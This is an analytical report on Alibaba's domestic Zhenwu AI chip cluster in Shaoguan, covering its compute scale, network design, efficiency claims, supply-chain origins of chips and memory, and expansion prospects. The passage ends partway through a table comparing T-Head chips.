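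OpenAI's plans were larger still. A 2025 article by Ford and colleagues, listed in the *‘AI hardware’ directory*, reported that the company's first Stargate data centre would hold up to 400,000 Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ascend 910C has a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation on sale at the time. On that estimate, if the site held its planned maximum of 400,000 chips and all were Blackwells, it would reach more than 900 exaflops, at least 300 times the Zhenwu cluster's peak.

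The cluster is also modest compared with China's newest projects. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, a domestically produced system designed for 100,000 cards, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). At the same conference Huawei showed its machine of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips, which 杨 put at one exaflops with 8-bit numbers. If it runs at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, as is common, roughly two to six of these machines would match the Zhenwu cluster.

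Electricity use is another measure of scale, and it doesn't depend on numerical precision. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the Chinese AI company Z.ai had started up a one-gigawatt data centre built entirely on Chinese chips. At 400 watts each, the 10,000 chips in Shaoguan draw four megawatts. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, the cluster would need less than 1% of the power of Z.ai's site at full capacity. Tom's Hardware doubted that China could soon produce enough chips to use the full gigawatt, so the difference in computing power between the two sites may be smaller.

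The cluster is a small addition to Alibaba's computing capacity. Alibaba Cloud's *Intelligent Computing Lingjun Overview* advertises "hundreds of exaflops" for Lingjun, its service for large AI jobs, without stating the precision. Even if Lingjun had only 100 exaflops at 16-bit precision, Shaoguan would add just 1% to 3%.

### The missing number

Knowing the 810E's peak speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic would settle most of this uncertainty. A figure near 120 trillion operations a second would confirm the Xining rating, while one near 300 trillion would more than double the estimate. T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026), and a public prospectus could include the chip's specifications.

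## Whether the 10,000 chips work as one machine

A single job can plausibly use the whole Shaoguan cluster, but neither Alibaba nor China Telecom has published a measurement of one doing so. The fraction of peak speed that a cluster delivers depends on its network, the software that divides the job, and how often parts fail.

In 2009, Alibaba Cloud proposed that "A data center is a single computer", according to China Daily (2024). Each chip in a training cluster works mainly from its own memory and has to exchange messages with the others, so the cluster isn't literally a single computer. A practical test is whether a job on 10,000 chips runs nearly ten times as fast as the same job on 1,000.

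### How one job spreads over thousands of chips

*Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), by Zhai, Cao and two colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, describes three ways to divide training.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different portions of the text and pool their corrections, called gradients, after each step. Pipeline parallelism divides a model by layers, so one group of chips computes the first layers and passes the results to the next group. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer, and the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer.

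Models with experts can also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. The software sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results. Zhai and colleagues point out that this traffic is uneven. A chip with a popular expert can delay the others.

Large jobs combine these methods. Suppose the Shaoguan cluster trains a model with 100 billion parameters and no experts. Tensor parallelism could split each layer over 16 chips, and pipeline parallelism could divide the layers among five such groups, so one copy of the model would occupy 80 chips. The cluster would then hold 125 copies. Each chip would store 1.25 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would take up 20 of its 96 gigabytes of memory.

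The table shows the estimated traffic in this example, assuming the model has 80 layers, represents each token between layers as 10,000 two-byte numbers, and processes eight million tokens per step.

| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data each chip sends per step | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results of multiplications | Four times per layer | About 150 GB | Scale-up link |
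| Pipeline | Results of a group of layers | At each boundary between groups | Under 3 GB | Scale-out network |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | About 5 GB | Scale-out network |
| Expert | Tokens and the experts' results | Four times per layer with experts | None in this example | Scale-up link if the experts fit in one group, otherwise both |

The scale-up link is the fast connection within a small group of chips, and the scale-out network is the slower one that joins the groups. At the H20's arithmetic speed and 40% utilisation, each step would take about eight seconds. Sending 150 gigabytes over a network connection of 50 gigabytes a second would take three of those eight seconds. Sending the same data over the 810E's scale-up link, at 700 gigabytes a second, would take 0.2 seconds, or 0.4 if T-Head's figure counts both directions together. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism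 within a scale-up group.

That group very probably has 16 chips in Shaoguan. 钟 (2026) reports in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* that the M890 raised the group size from 16 chips to 64, and the Xining contract also works out to 16 T-Head chips per server. With 16 chips per group, the cluster would consist of 625 groups.

The Ascend cluster in Shaoguan connects its chips in far larger groups. 中国新闻网 reported that its 11,520 chips form 30 supernodes, which works out to 384 chips each. Engineers can spread the experts of a large model over hundreds of chips there without using the slower network between groups. On the Zhenwu cluster, a model split across more than 16 chips has to use that network.

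Dividing the work also leaves chips idle for part of each step. In a pipeline of five groups, the last group waits until the first portion of text reaches it, and the first group finishes early. If the software cuts each copy's text into 32 portions, every chip is idle for about 11% of the step, even with a perfect network.

### Alibaba's HPN network

Alibaba Cloud designed its High-Performance Network (HPN) for training traffic. Ordinary cloud computing generates millions of small data flows, while training generates a few large bursts on each server, according to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of the design. Conventional networks use a formula that assigns flows to paths effectively at random. This spreads millions of small flows evenly, but a few large ones can easily congest one path while another stays empty.

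The 2024 version, HPN 7.0, connected servers with eight GPUs each. Every GPU had its own network card with two ports of 200 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes a second in total. Zhai and colleagues describe a network with two layers of switches. In the first layer, 16 switches joined about 1,000 GPUs into a segment. The second layer joined 15 segments into a "pod" of 15,000 GPUs. A conventional design would have needed three layers to connect that many.

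HPN also divided the pod into two planes, which are separate sets of switches and cables. Each network card had one port in each plane, and data stayed in the plane it entered. In the older design, flows converged unpredictably, and one port of a card could carry about three times as much traffic as the other. The two planes evened out the load and shortened the queues at the first-layer switches by 91.8%.

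The network also had to keep working if a switch failed. In most data centres, one switch connects a whole rack of servers, so they all go offline if it fails. Alibaba had already installed switches in pairs, but the two coordinated over a direct cable. If one switch stopped forwarding data while its control software kept running, the healthy one could shut itself down to avoid a conflict, taking the whole rack offline. Problems with these pairs caused more than 40% of Alibaba Cloud's major network failures over three years. HPN removed the cable and made the two independent switches look like a single device to the servers.

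Alibaba tested HPN by moving the training of one of its own models to it from the previous network. The training ran on more than 2,300 GPUs and became 14.9% faster. The test shows how much a network can affect training speed, but it used GPUs rather than Zhenwu chips, and less than a quarter as many as Shaoguan has.

Alibaba Cloud has since replaced this design with HPN 8.0, which it presented at its Apsara conference in September 2025, according to Forrester's *Alibaba Cloud's Path To AI-Native*. At the time, Alibaba Cloud said HPN 8.0 could connect up to 100,000 chips. By August 2026 the maximum was 130,000 chips of mixed types, with possible expansion to a million, 钟 reported.

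The launch coverage doesn't specify which network design the Shaoguan cluster uses. HPN is a plausible candidate because Alibaba Cloud supplied the system around the chips, and even the 2024 version of HPN could fit 10,000 chips in a single pod. But China Telecom owns the site and has its own network designs. Its research institute and Guangdong branch used a live network to test one designed for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom runs first AI DC optical-electrical test on live network*. HPN's test results therefore can't be treated as results for Shaoguan.

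### Four microseconds

The four-microsecond latency given by the builders is probably for the scale-out network. Scale-up links are much faster, and 钟 gives the M890's latency as under 150 nanoseconds, less than a twentieth of the builders' figure.

Its effect on training depends on how the chips add up their gradients. This operation, called an all-reduce, gives every chip the sum of all the chips' numbers. In a simple version the chips form a ring, and each passes portions of its data to its neighbour until every portion has gone round twice, once to collect the sum and once to distribute it. For N chips:

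time = 2(N − 1) × latency + 2 × (N − 1)/N × data ÷ connection speed

Adding up numbers from 10,000 chips in a ring takes about 20,000 steps, which at four microseconds each add 80 milliseconds of latency. If the chips combine their numbers in a tree instead, the sum passes through about 13 levels on the way up and as many on the way down, for a total of about 27 steps, or 0.1 milliseconds. Using a tree therefore cuts latency several hundredfold, far more than any likely improvement in the network would.

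Sending the data usually takes longer than the latency. The builders haven't published the speed of Shaoguan's network connections, so this estimate uses HPN 7.0's 50 gigabytes a second per chip. In the example above, each chip has 2.5 gigabytes of gradients and sends about five gigabytes, which takes 100 milliseconds. Each chip exchanges gradients only with the 124 others that hold the same part of the model, so the ring needs 125 chips rather than 10,000. Its latency is one millisecond, and halving that would save half a millisecond in a step of eight seconds.

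Cloud operators often add an extra header to each data packet to keep customers' traffic apart. In a March presentation, Alibaba Cloud (2026) said that one such method, VXLAN, added one microsecond of latency and reduced throughput by 1% in training on 1,000 GPUs. The header's 50 bytes caused some of that loss, so the added latency alone reduced throughput by less than 1%.

Latency matters more when a finished model writes an answer, because the messages are small and the next token can't start until the last one is complete. If 16 chips share every layer of an 80-layer model, they must combine results 160 times per token. If each combination takes eight steps through a tree, a latency of four microseconds per step would add about five milliseconds to every token, while 150 nanoseconds would add about 0.2 milliseconds.

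The latency figure is also a minimum, since 勃潺 wrote "as low as" four microseconds, and congestion can add more than four microseconds to it. On Alibaba's older network, a queue of 267 kilobytes built up at one switch port during training, which takes about 11 microseconds to clear at 200 gigabits a second. An average or worst-case latency under full load would be more informative.

The builders' claim that network use exceeds 95% at peak doesn't show how busy the chips are. Training traffic comes in bursts, so the connections can be nearly full for a moment in each step and almost idle for the rest of it.

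### "30%" and "nearly tenfold"

A percentage gain means little without its baseline, and the "general solutions" in 勃潺's report could be almost anything. At least four comparisons could produce a gain of about 30%:

- A specialised network against an ordinary one. HPN's measured gain of 14.9% is about half the claim, but Alibaba compared it with its own previous training network, and a weaker baseline would give a larger gain.
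- Better scheduling of jobs that share a network. Zhai and colleagues tested a scheduler called Crux for two weeks on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs, which reached 62% utilisation. Two of the best existing methods reached 48% and 49%, so Crux got 27% to 29% more work from the same chips.
- Closely connected groups of chips against ordinary servers. The computer maker Lenovo says that supernodes are over 30% more efficient than traditional servers, China Daily reported. The groups of 16 in Shaoguan are small for such a comparison.
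- Tuned software against untuned software on the same Zhenwu chips.

The tenfold claim can't describe the same measurement as the 30% efficiency gain, since a system can't do both 30% more work and nine times as much by the same standard. It is also implausible for training on identical hardware. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a 9.3-fold gain requires baseline utilisation below 11%. If the improved system reached a realistic 40%, the baseline would have been 4.3%, which would indicate a badly configured system.

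Inference fits much better. 勃潺 gave the related claim for whole servers in tokens per second, and compared throughput per chip with "traditional deployment", a phrase that suggests a way of installing a model. Serving ten users together instead of one at a time would by itself raise a chip's total output nearly tenfold, if arithmetic isn't the limit.

Software can make room for those extra users by storing parameters in fewer bits or by spreading a model's experts over more chips. It can also process prompts and write answers on separate chips, so that long prompts don't interrupt other users' answers. Alibaba Cloud offers this separation and expert parallelism on its M890 machines, according to 快科技's *阿里云真武M890超节点新增中卫可用区，单集群可达十万卡* (2026). If the builders used such methods in Shaoguan and compared them with a simple installation, a 9.3-fold gain would be credible, but it would come mostly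 from the software.

The investor website Parameter gives a different baseline, "prior technology generations". If that baseline is correct, some of the gain would come from newer chips. The site doesn't identify those generations, and the phrase may be a loose paraphrase of "traditional deployment".

### Failures and competing jobs

Even reliable parts fail often when a cluster has thousands of them. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper on data-centre network design, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a link failure in less than 30 minutes, even if each link failed only once in five years on average. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 chips with one link each would have a failure about every four and a half hours. At that rate, a training run of 93 days, the estimate for Qwen3-235B-A22B at the H20's speed, would have about 500 link failures.

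When a failure stops a training job, the cluster loses the time the repair takes and must also repeat all the work done since the last checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that the training software saves periodically. Zhai and colleagues found that Alibaba Cloud's customers typically saved a checkpoint every two to four hours. At three-hour intervals, a failure wipes out an hour and a half of work on average. If every link failure stopped the job, the cluster would lose about a third of its computing time. Saving more often reduces the loss but adds to the cost of checkpointing, which was already about 5% of the total cost of training at the usual intervals.

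Most of this loss is avoidable if a failed link only slows the job down, so HPN gives each network card two routes. A slow chip is harder to deal with than a dead one because all the other chips wait for it at the end of each step, which makes every machine appear slow. Monitoring tools that take one reading a second often can't identify the cause, so Alibaba's engineers tried tools that take more than 10,000 readings a second and match them with the training program's activity.

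Customers who share a cluster also slow each other down. In part of Alibaba Cloud's production system, 36.3% of jobs, which together used 51% of the GPUs, competed with another job for a connection at some point. In one case, running two large training jobs at once lowered GPU utilisation by 12.8 percentage points. China Telecom rents out the Shaoguan cluster in small portions, so on an ordinary day the cluster probably runs many separate jobs. Its efficiency then depends more on scheduling than on whether all 10,000 chips can work together.

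*Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice* (丁, 张 et al., 2024) describes the system of 18,432 domestic chips that the state-owned operator China Mobile built. Its all-reduce speed exceeded 35 gigabytes a second, and the load on its network connections differed by less than 10%. If each chip in Shaoguan could send gradients at that speed, the exchange in the example above would take about 0.14 seconds, still a small part of an eight-second step. These measurements make it credible that a domestic cluster of this size can work well, but they come from different chips and a different network, and network speed alone doesn't determine utilisation.

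When Sugon opened its 100,000-card system in July 2026, Li Bin, a senior vice-president of the company, told Yang that the hardest part of building a larger cluster was getting the performance and efficiency it should have. He said a weakness in any part lowers the performance and efficiency of the whole cluster.

### Moving software from Nvidia's chips

Most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. T-Head's equivalent is called SAIL. According to 钟, the frameworks that developers use most run on SAIL without changes to customers' code. They include PyTorch, for building models, and Megatron-LM, which divides training among many chips. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reported that T-Head open-sourced the Zhenwu software stack in July 2026.

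How much work it takes to move a customer's program to the Zhenwu chip depends on how the program is written. A program written entirely in PyTorch calls ready-made operations, so SAIL only has to supply its own version of each. Programs with custom CUDA code need a compiler that can translate it for the Zhenwu chip. Alibaba Cloud's programming guide for the 810E shows an unmodified Nvidia sample program running, so the compiler can handle at least some CUDA code unchanged. Code that relies on the internal details of an Nvidia chip usually needs rewriting.

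CUDA code moved to a Zhenwu chip may work but run slowly, because developers tune such code to the memory sizes and timing of a particular Nvidia chip. Developers also have to check that training still converges after the move, since small differences in rounding can build up over a long run.

The promoters of the Shaoguan Ascend cluster openly acknowledged such problems. Tang listed three long-standing difficulties with domestic hardware: adapting software, a shortage of the specialised operations that new types of model need, and unstable training of very large models. Open-source code helps with the shortage because customers can add missing operations themselves. It helps less with stability, which engineers can test only on a large cluster.

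### Evidence of training on Zhenwu

The public evidence that Zhenwu chips run large models is much stronger than the evidence that they have trained them. Two of the largest Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, were available to users on M890 chips by August 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). This doesn't show that the chips trained either model, because a model can be trained on one company's chips and run on another's.

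T-Head said in January 2026 that it had optimised the 810E for both training and running Qwen models, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone completed a full-scale training run on the chip. 钟 cites official data that the M890 is three times as fast as the 810E in training models for self-driving cars and robots, so Alibaba has apparently trained such models on both chips. But these models are often much smaller than the largest language models and may need only a few servers.

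The strongest evidence that the chips can work as one machine is still Eddie Wu's November statement about training the next Qwen model on Alibaba's own chips. But he set a target of early 2027 for training at the largest scale, which implies that the chips didn't yet support training at that scale in November, seven months after the Shaoguan launch. Wu was describing Alibaba's own training, not work on China Telecom's cluster. No large model has been publicly identified as trained in Shaoguan.

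### A test at two sizes

The most useful missing measurement is the speed of one training job on all 10,000 chips, compared with the same job on about 1,000. The builders would need to name the model and the numerical precision, and run the larger job for several weeks so that the average speed reflects failures and restarts.

If each chip matched the H20's arithmetic speed and ran at 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would process about 4.5 million tokens a second when training a model like Qwen3-235B-A22B. If 1,000 chips processed 500,000 tokens a second on the same job, perfect scaling would give the full cluster 5 million. A measured 4.5 million would then be 90% of perfect scaling, and 2.5 million would be 50%. This comparison doesn't require the 810E's peak speed, so the builders could show how well the cluster scales without publishing that figure.

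## How far the cluster is fully domestic

The Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster was designed in China and its processors may have been made there, but its memory probably comes from abroad. T-Head's published specifications for the 810E list neither the foundry nor the memory supplier, so the evidence on both comes from press reports and inference.

### What "domestic" can mean

Alibaba Cloud's phrase "fully domestic" could mean any of four things, from the least demanding to the most:

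| Meaning | What has to be Chinese | Support in the builders' words |
|---|---|---|
| Designed in China | The chip's architecture and software | Explicit and detailed |
| Manufactured in China | The foundry that makes the processor | Implied by "fully domestic" |
| Chinese parts throughout | Memory, packaging, host processors and network switches as well | Only if "fully" is literal |
| Independent of foreign technology | Chipmaking machines, chemicals and design software as well | No specific claim |

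On its website, T-Head calls the chip's computing architecture, chip-to-chip links and software "self-developed" (自研), Huanqiu reported in January 2026. That describes the chip's design, and a company can design a chip itself but have it made abroad, as Apple does with the iPhone processors that TSMC manufactures. 勃潺's phrase "independently developed" also describes design. The phrase "domestically manufactured chips" is w.media's wording, not a quotation from the builders.

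### Chip design and manufacture

The claim of Chinese design is well supported. Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging its own chip research unit with C-Sky Microsystems, a chip design company it had bought that year, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). Alibaba Cloud also publishes the 810E's programming guide. But engineers need specialised software to lay out and check a chip's billions of transistors, and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead that market. In its description of the chip, T-Head doesn't say whose software it used.

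There is less evidence about manufacturing. The claim that the chip uses a "domestic 7-nanometre process" seems to have originated in a September 2025 article in the trade publication EE Times China about the state television footage from Xining. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation, and lower numbers mean denser transistors.) TrendForce summarised the article in English, adding that the parts for each card cost 40% less than those for Nvidia's H20, but did not name a foundry. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head PPU* gives the same process and 40% saving, so he probably drew on the same account.

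The footage may not have shown the manufacturing process. TrendForce's list of what it showed includes memory, link speed, interface and power consumption, but not the process.

The *Wall Street Journal* separately reported in August 2025 that Alibaba was testing a new AI chip made in China, whereas TSMC had made its predecessor (Goreja, 2025, *Alibaba develops new AI chip*). The Chinese manufacturer was again unnamed.

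That chip may not have been the 810E. According to eWeek's *New Alibaba AI Chip Could Replace Nvidia Hardware in China*, the *Journal* described it as a chip for inference, not training, while T-Head offers the 810E for both. T-Head's roadmap also dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024, more than a year before the reported tests. But the footage from Xining appeared only weeks after the *Journal*'s report, so the two chips could be the same.

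eWeek attributes Alibaba's move away from TSMC to US restrictions imposed in 2025. If the 810E was in production before then, as the roadmap date allows, TSMC could have made the early chips and a Chinese foundry the later ones. The Shaoguan cluster could contain chips from either.

If a Chinese foundry made them, it was probably SMIC, the country's largest. SMIC has been shipping 7-nanometre chips since about 2022, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*

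### Memory and packaging

T-Head says the 810E uses HBM2e memory but does not say who makes it. The number of chips shipped is a clue to the supplier. If each of the roughly 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by April 2026 had 96 gigabytes of memory in 16-gigabyte stacks, T-Head needed about 3.4 million stacks.

Chinese companies could hardly have supplied that many. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that the Chinese memory maker JHICC produced HBM2e only on a limited scale, mainly for testing and niche uses. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was concentrating on newer types. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that CXMT would make only about two million stacks of all kinds in 2026, most of them after the Shaoguan cluster opened. Most of Zhenwu's memory therefore very probably came from foreign companies. The 10,000 chips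 in Shaoguan need only about 60,000 stacks, so a small Chinese supplier could have equipped this one cluster, but there is no evidence that one did.

According to TrendForce's summary, the 810E uses "2.5D packaging", which places the processor and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. It isn't clear whether "domestic" in that summary covers the packaging as well as the 7-nanometre process. The packaging could plausibly be Chinese, since China has large packaging companies. Two of them, JCET and Tongfu, are building capacity for the more difficult job of stacking memory, according to Patel and colleagues.

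### Servers, network and software

AI chips need an ordinary host processor in the same server to start programs and supply data. The builders don't mention the host processors in their claims about the cluster's origin. T-Head designs one, the Yitian 710, but it is a 5-nanometre chip from 2021, when no Chinese foundry could make chips that dense. A Yitian host processor would therefore be Chinese in design but not in manufacture, while an Intel or AMD processor would be foreign in both.

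The company that assembled the servers may also be foreign. TrendForce's *Alibaba Reportedly Unveils AI Chip Rivaling NVIDIA’s H20* identifies Inventec, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as Alibaba's main server supplier, though not specifically for Shaoguan.

T-Head designed the links that join the 810Es within a server. It also has its own switch chip for larger groups of chips, the ICN Switch 1.0, but Alibaba launched it a month after the cluster opened, in May 2026, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026). The launch coverage doesn't identify the switches in the wider network between servers. These switches deserve attention because Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made both Huawei's data-centre processors and the switches for its scale-up links, with shell companies placing the orders for the switches.

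The software is the most clearly Chinese part after the chip design. T-Head wrote the software that runs on its chips and has published the code. The frameworks above it began at foreign companies, PyTorch at Meta and Megatron-LM at Nvidia. But both are open source, so Alibaba can keep using and changing its copies even if trade restrictions cut off foreign supplies such as memory.

### Huawei's Ascend 910C

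Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, is the best-documented case of a Chinese design with foreign parts. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had designed the chip entirely in China but that TSMC had made the vast majority of the processors in it and in the earlier 910B. Every sample that the US government, the analysis company TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC silicon. US sanctions barred Huawei from buying from TSMC directly, so it acquired about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. These yielded more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips.

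The memory was foreign too. Patel and colleagues identified Samsung as the main supplier. TechInsights took several 910Cs apart and found HBM2E from Samsung and from SK Hynix in two different samples, according to *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

These findings raise the same question about Zhenwu. The 810E uses the same generation of memory as the 910C, its reported manufacturing process is of the same class, and T-Head and Huawei had the same few Chinese suppliers to choose from. But the findings don't settle it, because T-Head is a different company with its own contracts. T-Head may have bought from TSMC openly while that was legal, or gone to SMIC from the start.

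The 910C is also a reason to be cautious about the word "domestic" in Chinese publicity. A China Telecom manager called the Shaoguan Ascend cluster entirely Chinese, but its speed suggests that it uses 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the 910Cs made in 2026 to use stockpiled Samsung memory or smuggled HBM. If the cluster does use 910Cs, the manager was probably wrong about the memory.

### Why memory is the hardest part to replace

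A designer can compensate for a less advanced processor by using more silicon, as Huawei does by putting two dies in one package, but has fewer options for memory. The main alternative to HBM is the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, which is much slower. Huawei apparently used something similar in its Ascend 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. It sells the 950PR for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less.

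HBM is difficult to make because a single bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a stack has eight layers, and each layer and its connections work 96% of the time, about 72% of stacks will work. At 85% per layer, only about 27% will.

Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a type of memory two generations newer than the 810E's, meets specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader, according to a Reuters report of 28 October relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). CXMT must therefore start between two and four times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, because Chinese chip designers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere.

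T-Head is a possible customer for CXMT's advanced memory. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported the small-scale production of this memory in August 2026. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that T-Head and its Chinese competitor Cambricon were testing it and could use it in products in 2027 if all went to plan. The memory is the wrong type for the 810E and also came too late for the Shaoguan cluster.

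Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, but the memory's source was unknown.

Chinese foundries are further along. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and denser chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They expected memory supply, not SMIC's capacity, to limit Huawei's output. The Chinese government seemed to agree, because in trade talks it asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and the machines for making it, but not those on TSMC or on lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

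Ahmad and Wagner examined a Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, is about as dense as TSMC's N6. Sources disagree on whether N+3 suits large AI chips. TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that too few large chips made with it would work. However, Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3, with dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for the 910C.

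Huawei may be getting round the problem TechInsights describes by using smaller dies. With an average of one defect per five square centimetres, about 26% of the larger dies would have no defects, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. The dispute matters more for future Zhenwu models than for the 810E, which reportedly uses an ordinary 7-nanometre process.

SMIC isn't "domestic" in the strictest sense either. It makes its advanced chips with American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and it imports some chemicals that only one foreign supplier sells. CXMT buys Japanese equipment to make the vertical connections in its memory stacks. Probably no advanced AI chip from a Chinese foundry is independent of foreign technology yet.

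### Whether partial dependence matters

The cluster may not need an entirely Chinese supply chain. Its chips will keep working if foreign suppliers cut China off, so the builders would need new ones only for repairs and expansion. If 5% of the chips failed each year, replacing them would take 500 chips and about 3,000 memory stacks.

Even the whole cluster uses only a small share of China's HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the last month before the deadline. The 60,000 stacks in Shaoguan are less than 0.5% of that stockpile.

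The processors would be a similarly small order. If each 810E has one die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a chipmaking machine can print, and only 30% of the dies work, SMIC would need about 550 wafers for 10,000 chips. That is less than 1% of a month's output at its forecast 2026 capacity.

This argument works for one cluster, but less well for Zhenwu as a whole. Patel and colleagues believe that most of the stockpile went to Huawei, and T-Head's share is unknown. Epoch AI expected the stock to run out during 2026. What remains is mostly HBM2e, an old type of memory that suits the 810E. The M890 probably uses something newer, because its 144 gigabytes would take nine of the largest HBM2e stacks.

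New Chinese memory can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, and that this, plus a little from a smaller company, will be enough for about 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. By the same figures, the remaining 25% would be enough for about 47,000 chips with 144 gigabytes each, the amount in the M890, and Alibaba would have to share it with Cambricon, Baidu and others. Even that may be an overestimate, since Downing reported that volume production had not begun by late November.

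The shortage is already raising prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive, Popa reported. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Alibaba can probably keep the Shaoguan cluster running on partly foreign parts, but building more clusters like it will depend on how much memory the company has stored or can still buy.

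### What would settle the question

A teardown of an 810E would identify most of its suppliers. Analysts open the package, read the markings on the silicon and measure its smallest features, which differ between foundries. They would need several chips made on different dates, since a designer can change suppliers partway through production. A single chip could be misleading, as with the 910C, whose two samples contained memory from different makers.

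T-Head's planned listing in Hong Kong could provide the information without a teardown. Alibaba disclosed the confidential September filing on 10 November. The exchange has allowed Alibaba to go ahead with the spin-off but has yet to approve the listing, according to TechNode. Hong Kong prospectuses normally report how much a company buys from its five largest suppliers and what each one sells to it, though they often replace the names with letters. T-Head would also have to warn investors about serious risks to its supply, and those warnings should reveal whether it depends on foreign memory even if the supplier is not named.

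Neither source would necessarily cover the host processors and network switches in Shaoguan. China Telecom could show whether those are domestic just by publishing their model numbers.

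## Whether the site can grow to 100,000 chips

Shaoguan probably has the land and electricity for 100,000 Zhenwu chips, but neither Alibaba nor China Telecom has publicly committed to installing them by any date. The chips are harder to get than the land and electricity, because Alibaba wants T-Head's best chips for itself. The Zhenwu 810E could also be two generations old by the time a large expansion opens.

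### What the builders have promised

In coverage of the launch, Quartz reported that the two companies expect the site to grow to 100,000 chips, w.media wrote that it "could eventually" reach that number, and McNamee called the expansion a plan. None of these reports gives a date, a budget, a chip model or the name of the company that would pay. China Telecom owns and operates the data centre, so Alibaba needs its agreement to expand the cluster there.

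Neither company appears to have announced any progress on the expansion since April. The closest thing to an announcement is an August report by the financial news service Cailian Press, carried by 东方财富网, that China Telecom was building the second phase of its Shaoguan data centre and Alibaba was still bringing very large computing projects to the city. The report doesn't link either development to the Zhenwu cluster, and the new buildings could just as well hold Huawei machines.

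### Where the chips would come from

China Telecom was a T-Head customer by May 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* (2026). Growing the site to 100,000 chips would take another 90,000, equal to 16% of the 560,000 that T-Head had shipped by then. That is about four months of shipments at the average rate, if shipments began in the second quarter of 2024, the date T-Head's roadmap gives for the 810E.

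Current output is probably higher than that average, but T-Head has not published a newer total. Bloomberg still used the 560,000 figure in September, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) reported that T-Head expects annual shipments to grow substantially. How far they can grow depends on the foundry and memory supply.

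Alibaba's own needs are growing too. Eddie Wu said in November that T-Head would supply the vast majority of the AI chips Alibaba adds from 2027, 陈 reported, with other Chinese chips covering part of its internal inference. China Telecom would therefore be asking for 90,000 chips just as Alibaba, T-Head's parent company, becomes a much larger customer.

### The M890 and the V900

T-Head has moved on from the 810E to the M890 since the cluster opened. Alibaba Cloud began renting out M890 supernodes from Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in August and opened a second location in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, on 7 December, Yicai reported. Alibaba chose both places ahead of Shaoguan, although 钟 reported that other regions would follow.

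In May, T-Head planned to launch its next chip, the V900, in the third quarter of 2027, but Wu has since moved mass production up to the first quarter. He expects large-scale commercial use of V900 supernode clusters in the second quarter and another chip, the J900, in 2028, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026).

| Chip | Memory | Link between chips | Performance, by T-Head's claims (810E = 1) | Number equal to 90,000 810Es |
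|---|---|---|---|---|
| 810E | 96 GB | 700 GB/s | 1 | 90,000 |
| M890 | 144 GB | 800 GB/s | 3 | 30,000 |
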